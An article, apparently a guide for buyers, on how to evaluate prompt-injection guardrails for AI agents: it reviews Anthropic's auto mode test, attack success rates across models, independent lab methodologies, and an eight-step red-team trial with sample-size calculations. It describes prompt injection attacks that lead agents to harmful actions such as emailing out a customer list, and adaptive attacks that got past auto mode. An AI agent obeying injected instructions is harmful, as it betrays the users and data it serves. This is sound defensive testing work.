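Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a commissioned test in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Trajectory Labs ran the test, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and running each one ten times. In auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's tool calls so that the user isn't asked to approve them, and another check scans tool results for injections.

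The 720 attempts on a model were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, so they may not be independent. If they were, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the true success rate at about 0.4%. If each scenario either always works or never does, the test contains only 72 independent results, and the upper limit is about 4%. At that rate, an attacker with 20 different attacks of the same kind would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

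Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were not designed to get past auto mode. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a later attempt aimed at auto mode succeeded in 60 to 80% of runs, though each sample had only five runs.

The zero is also little help in judging how much protection auto mode adds. Trajectory Labs ran the attacks with the automatic check off too, and tested OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, the same way.

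| Agent | Attack success without the check | Attack success with the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, average for Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

If the 0.09% covers the same three Claude models, it means two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode could have prevented at most two attacks. Under AMTSO's draft rule, almost none of the other attempts would count as valid cases for testing the check. On Codex, OpenAI's check cut successes from about 137 to 42, so the test provides more information about that check than about Anthropic's. Anthropic says the results mainly measure the underlying models, partly because the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. It also notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of its check.

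Anthropic's other safety figures for auto mode include some failures. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one approval request in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89% of these commands and let through 11%, while the testers refused only 13.6%. This is good evidence that auto mode is better than routine human approval.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those in auto mode, 2.4% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Neither rate describes ordinary use, because the sample included only flagged sessions.

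Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic improved the classifier. Apollo then retested it on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The retest on unseen attacks is better evidence of improvement than a retest on the attacks Anthropic had studied, but vendors seldom publish one.

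Some public claims were broader than these results support. Willison (2026) quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying, shortly before publication, that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action, but wants more independent confirmation that it stops prompt injection.

Attacks on a model can also fail every time in one setting and succeed in another. No attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts on a more general test by the security company Gray Swan. The gap was far larger for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without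 safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. With safeguards, they still succeeded 57.1% of the time within 200 attempts. A buyer should therefore look for a test in the setting where the agent will work.

### SecureIQLab and NSS Labs

Independent laboratories can test every product against the same attacks, which a buyer can't easily do with many vendors. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists 18 products that the laboratory considered for its test. The list includes Check Point's Lakera, SentinelOne's Prompt Security and Google's Model Armor, but not the guardrails from AWS or Microsoft.

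The plan has 32 scenarios. Eight test what goes into the model, 13 test what comes out, and three test the documents an application retrieves. The other eight test for false alarms, for example on security training material that quotes an attack, or on a 16-digit number that isn't a payment card. Only five of the 24 attack scenarios have prompt injection in their titles. Others cover things like invented citations and floods of requests, so a high total score doesn't necessarily mean strong protection against injections.

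SecureIQLab's test plan excludes standalone firewalls for agents and MCP servers. One scenario tests whether a product can stop unsafe use of plugins, but SecureIQLab says it does not assess complete systems for controlling agents. A company buying protection for an email agent would need further tests of tool calls, tool descriptions and memory.

SecureIQLab uses each vendor's recommended default settings. This shows what a customer gets before any custom tuning, but it leaves products at different false-positive rates. The scoring also gives credit for logging.

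| What the product does | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Blocks the attack and logs it | 100% |
| Blocks it without a useful log | 75% |
| Logs it but lets it through | 25% |
| Neither | 0% |

A product that blocks and logs 70% of attacks and misses the rest gets the same 70% score as one that blocks and logs 60% and only logs the other 40%. The second product would let through a third more attacks, so a buyer who wants to prevent data theft should ask for the number of attacks blocked in each scenario.

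SecureIQLab says that it funds the test itself and that no vendor commissioned it. But it sells vendors the right to use their results in marketing, which gives it an interest in results that vendors want to advertise. Its rules limit this influence. Vendors have two weeks to dispute their results, and any change to the scoring applies to every product. A vendor may withdraw only for certain reasons, such as the product not being generally available yet. The published results still list a withdrawn product, as "Participant, not tested" or "Tested, not published", so buyers can see which results are missing.

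The plan scheduled the results for 20 July 2026, subject to delays, with public versions to appear on SecureIQLab's website. Buyers should look for the comparative report there and check which product versions it covers.

NSS Labs (2026), another security testing company, announced its method for testing "AI Protection Systems" on 28 April. The method covers eight areas, including prompt injection, data theft, agents' use of tools, and speed. The company plans to use hundreds of thousands of attack variations and doesn't give vendors full access to the test cases in advance, which makes it harder for them to prepare for specific ones. Unlike SecureIQLab's plan, the method includes agent security as a separate area.

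NSS Labs tests each product against the features its vendor publicly documents. This avoids penalising a text filter for not controlling tools, but it means two products may undergo different tests. A buyer should compare them only in areas where both have results.

The laboratory also has ties to vendors. NSS Labs developed two white papers on AI security with AWS, F5 and Microsoft, which all sell guardrails. One of the papers argues that many companies' AI systems fail basic guardrail tests, as Knowles reported in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (2026). Keysight Technologies, which makes test equipment, is the lead partner for the testing programme. These ties don't show that the results will be biased, but buyers should ask who pays for each test and whether a vendor can stop publication.

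NSS Labs had announced no results for AI protection systems by the end of June 2026, but its other reports give some idea of what to expect. For example, *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026) covers a cloud service that filters employees' internet traffic. It reports the exact version, the use of recommended or default settings, and counts as well as percentages.

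Those counts let readers find mistakes that they couldn't find from percentages alone. The report gives an exploit block rate of 99.05%, or "311 of 317", but 311 of 317 is 98.1%. The correct count is probably 314, which gives 99.05% and also fits the separate rates for exploits of different severity.

### A buyer's trial

A company still has to test a guardrail on its own application, because no laboratory has its traffic, tools or permissions. The company with the email agent, for example, could compare two guardrails in eight steps, using a copy of the agent with invented customer data for any test in which an attack might cause harm.

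1. **Agree on the rules.** The company writes down what counts as harm, how many false alarms it can accept, how long a check may take and how it will score missing verdicts. It also records the version and settings of each guardrail. If it changes these rules after seeing the results, it can make either product win.

2. **Confirm the attacks with both guardrails off.** The tester runs each attack several times on the unprotected agent and keeps those that lead to harm, such as an email that sends out the customer list.

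3. **Check the connections.** AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026) recommends checking that no part of the application can call the model directly and avoid the guardrail. The tester should also make the guardrail time out, and check that the agent stops safely and records the failure. A single test conversation should include a blocked request, a blocked reply and a forbidden tool call, because each one interrupts the application at a different point.

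4. **Run both guardrails on real traffic in observe-only mode.** Both guardrails see the same messages. Staff then read the flagged messages and decide which are real attacks. They don't have to read everything to estimate the false-positive rate, because attacks are rare and nearly all the unflagged messages will be legitimate. A sample of unflagged messages is still worth reading, since it may contain attacks that both products missed.

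5. **Choose the thresholds and freeze them.** The company uses the first part of the traffic to find a threshold at which each product flags the same acceptable share of legitimate messages, say 0.1%. It then measures the false-positive rate on later traffic without changing anything. If a product has only three sensitivity settings, the rates may not match exactly, and the company should report both.

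6. **Run the unseen attacks.** Someone outside both vendors prepares these attacks, including some that have never appeared in public, and confirms them as in step 2. The vendors may help to set up their products, but they don't see the attacks beforehand. The tester now turns on blocking and checks what reached the attacker's test mailbox as well as what each guardrail flagged.

7. **Give an attacker a fixed budget.** A skilled tester or an automated tool gets, for example, 20 scenarios and up to 50 attempts at each, with the same budget for each guardrail and for the unprotected agent. The attacker sees only what an outsider would see. The company records how many scenarios the attacker broke after 1, 10 and 50 attempts.

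8. **Repeat the tests after updates.** The same applies after a change to the model, the agent's tools or the settings. For a hosted guardrail, the company should also run a smaller test on a schedule.

The adaptive round in step 7 is too small to rank two similar products. If the attacker breaks 8 of 20 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 64%. The round is mainly useful for finding out whether a persistent attacker can get through at all, and with how much effort.

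Retests can change a buyer's decision within weeks. In November 2025, NSS Labs published tests of seven network firewalls, and its testing partner CyberRatings gave "Caution" ratings to products from Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks because attackers could evade them. Both vendors released new versions, and both products had "Recommended" ratings 20 days after the first results. A buyer who relied on the new rating but still ran the old version would have remained vulnerable to evasion.

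A hosted guardrail runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor receives every attack used in step 6, and those attacks are unseen only in the first test. The company can hold back a third of its attacks for later retests and ask the vendor to agree not to train on the others.

The company should also read the contract before the trial begins. Some software licences forbid customers from publishing benchmark results without the vendor's consent, and the terms of a hosted service may forbid attacks on it, even in a test. The company can get written permission for both more easily before signing. Restrictions on publishing also mean that buyers may never see unfavourable results.

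### How many attacks and messages the trial needs

To tell a guardrail that detects 95% of attacks from one that detects 90%, the company needs about 430 valid attacks for each product. With that many, a real difference of this size would be statistically significant in 80% of trials, which statisticians call 80% power. The usual approximation, for two detection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a 5% significance level, is:

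attacks per product = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The number rises quickly as the difference gets smaller.

| Detection rates to tell apart | Valid attacks per product |
| --- | --- |
| 95% and 85% | About 140 |
| 95% and 90% | About 430 |
| 95% and 93% | About 2,200 |

The formula assumes that each product faces a different random sample of attacks. If both face the same attacks, the company can compare the results attack by attack and may need fewer. For example, about 220 shared attacks would be enough if the better product misses 5% of attacks, the other misses 10%, and four-fifths of the attacks the better product misses also get past the other. If the two products' misses are unrelated, using the same attacks reduces the number needed by almost nothing, so 430 is a safer number to plan for.

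These attacks must all work on the unprotected agent, so the company has to start with more candidates. If 60% work, it needs about 720. If only 2.3% work, as in Shaw's test of GPT-5.6 Terra, it would need nearly 19,000. A company in that position could run the trial on a weaker model, where more attacks work. That would show which guardrail stops more attacks, but not how much protection either would add to the model the company uses.

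Rewordings of one attack are not independent samples, and neither are the ten runs of each scenario in the Claude Code test. A tester who can write only 100 distinct attacks should report that number and accept that the trial will detect only large differences.

By the rule of three, the 3,000 clean messages mentioned earlier support a claimed false alarm rate below 0.1% if none of them triggers an alarm. If any does, the company needs more messages to support the same claim.

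| False alarms | Legitimate messages needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |

The company should choose one of these rows before the trial. If it keeps adding messages until the result looks good, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

A guardrail that meets the claim can still fail this test. If its true false-positive rate is 0.05%, it has a 22% chance of processing 3,000 messages without a false alarm. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. Failing a test of this size therefore leaves the vendor's claim unconfirmed but doesn't show that it is false.

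Collecting the messages is usually easy. An email agent that handles 500 messages a day would process 3,000 in six days. But many of those may be replies in the same threads or copies of one newsletter, and a guardrail will tend to classify such related messages all correctly or all incorrectly. The company can count each thread or newsletter once and run the trial for longer, including a busy period such as the end of a quarter, when emails may differ from the usual ones.
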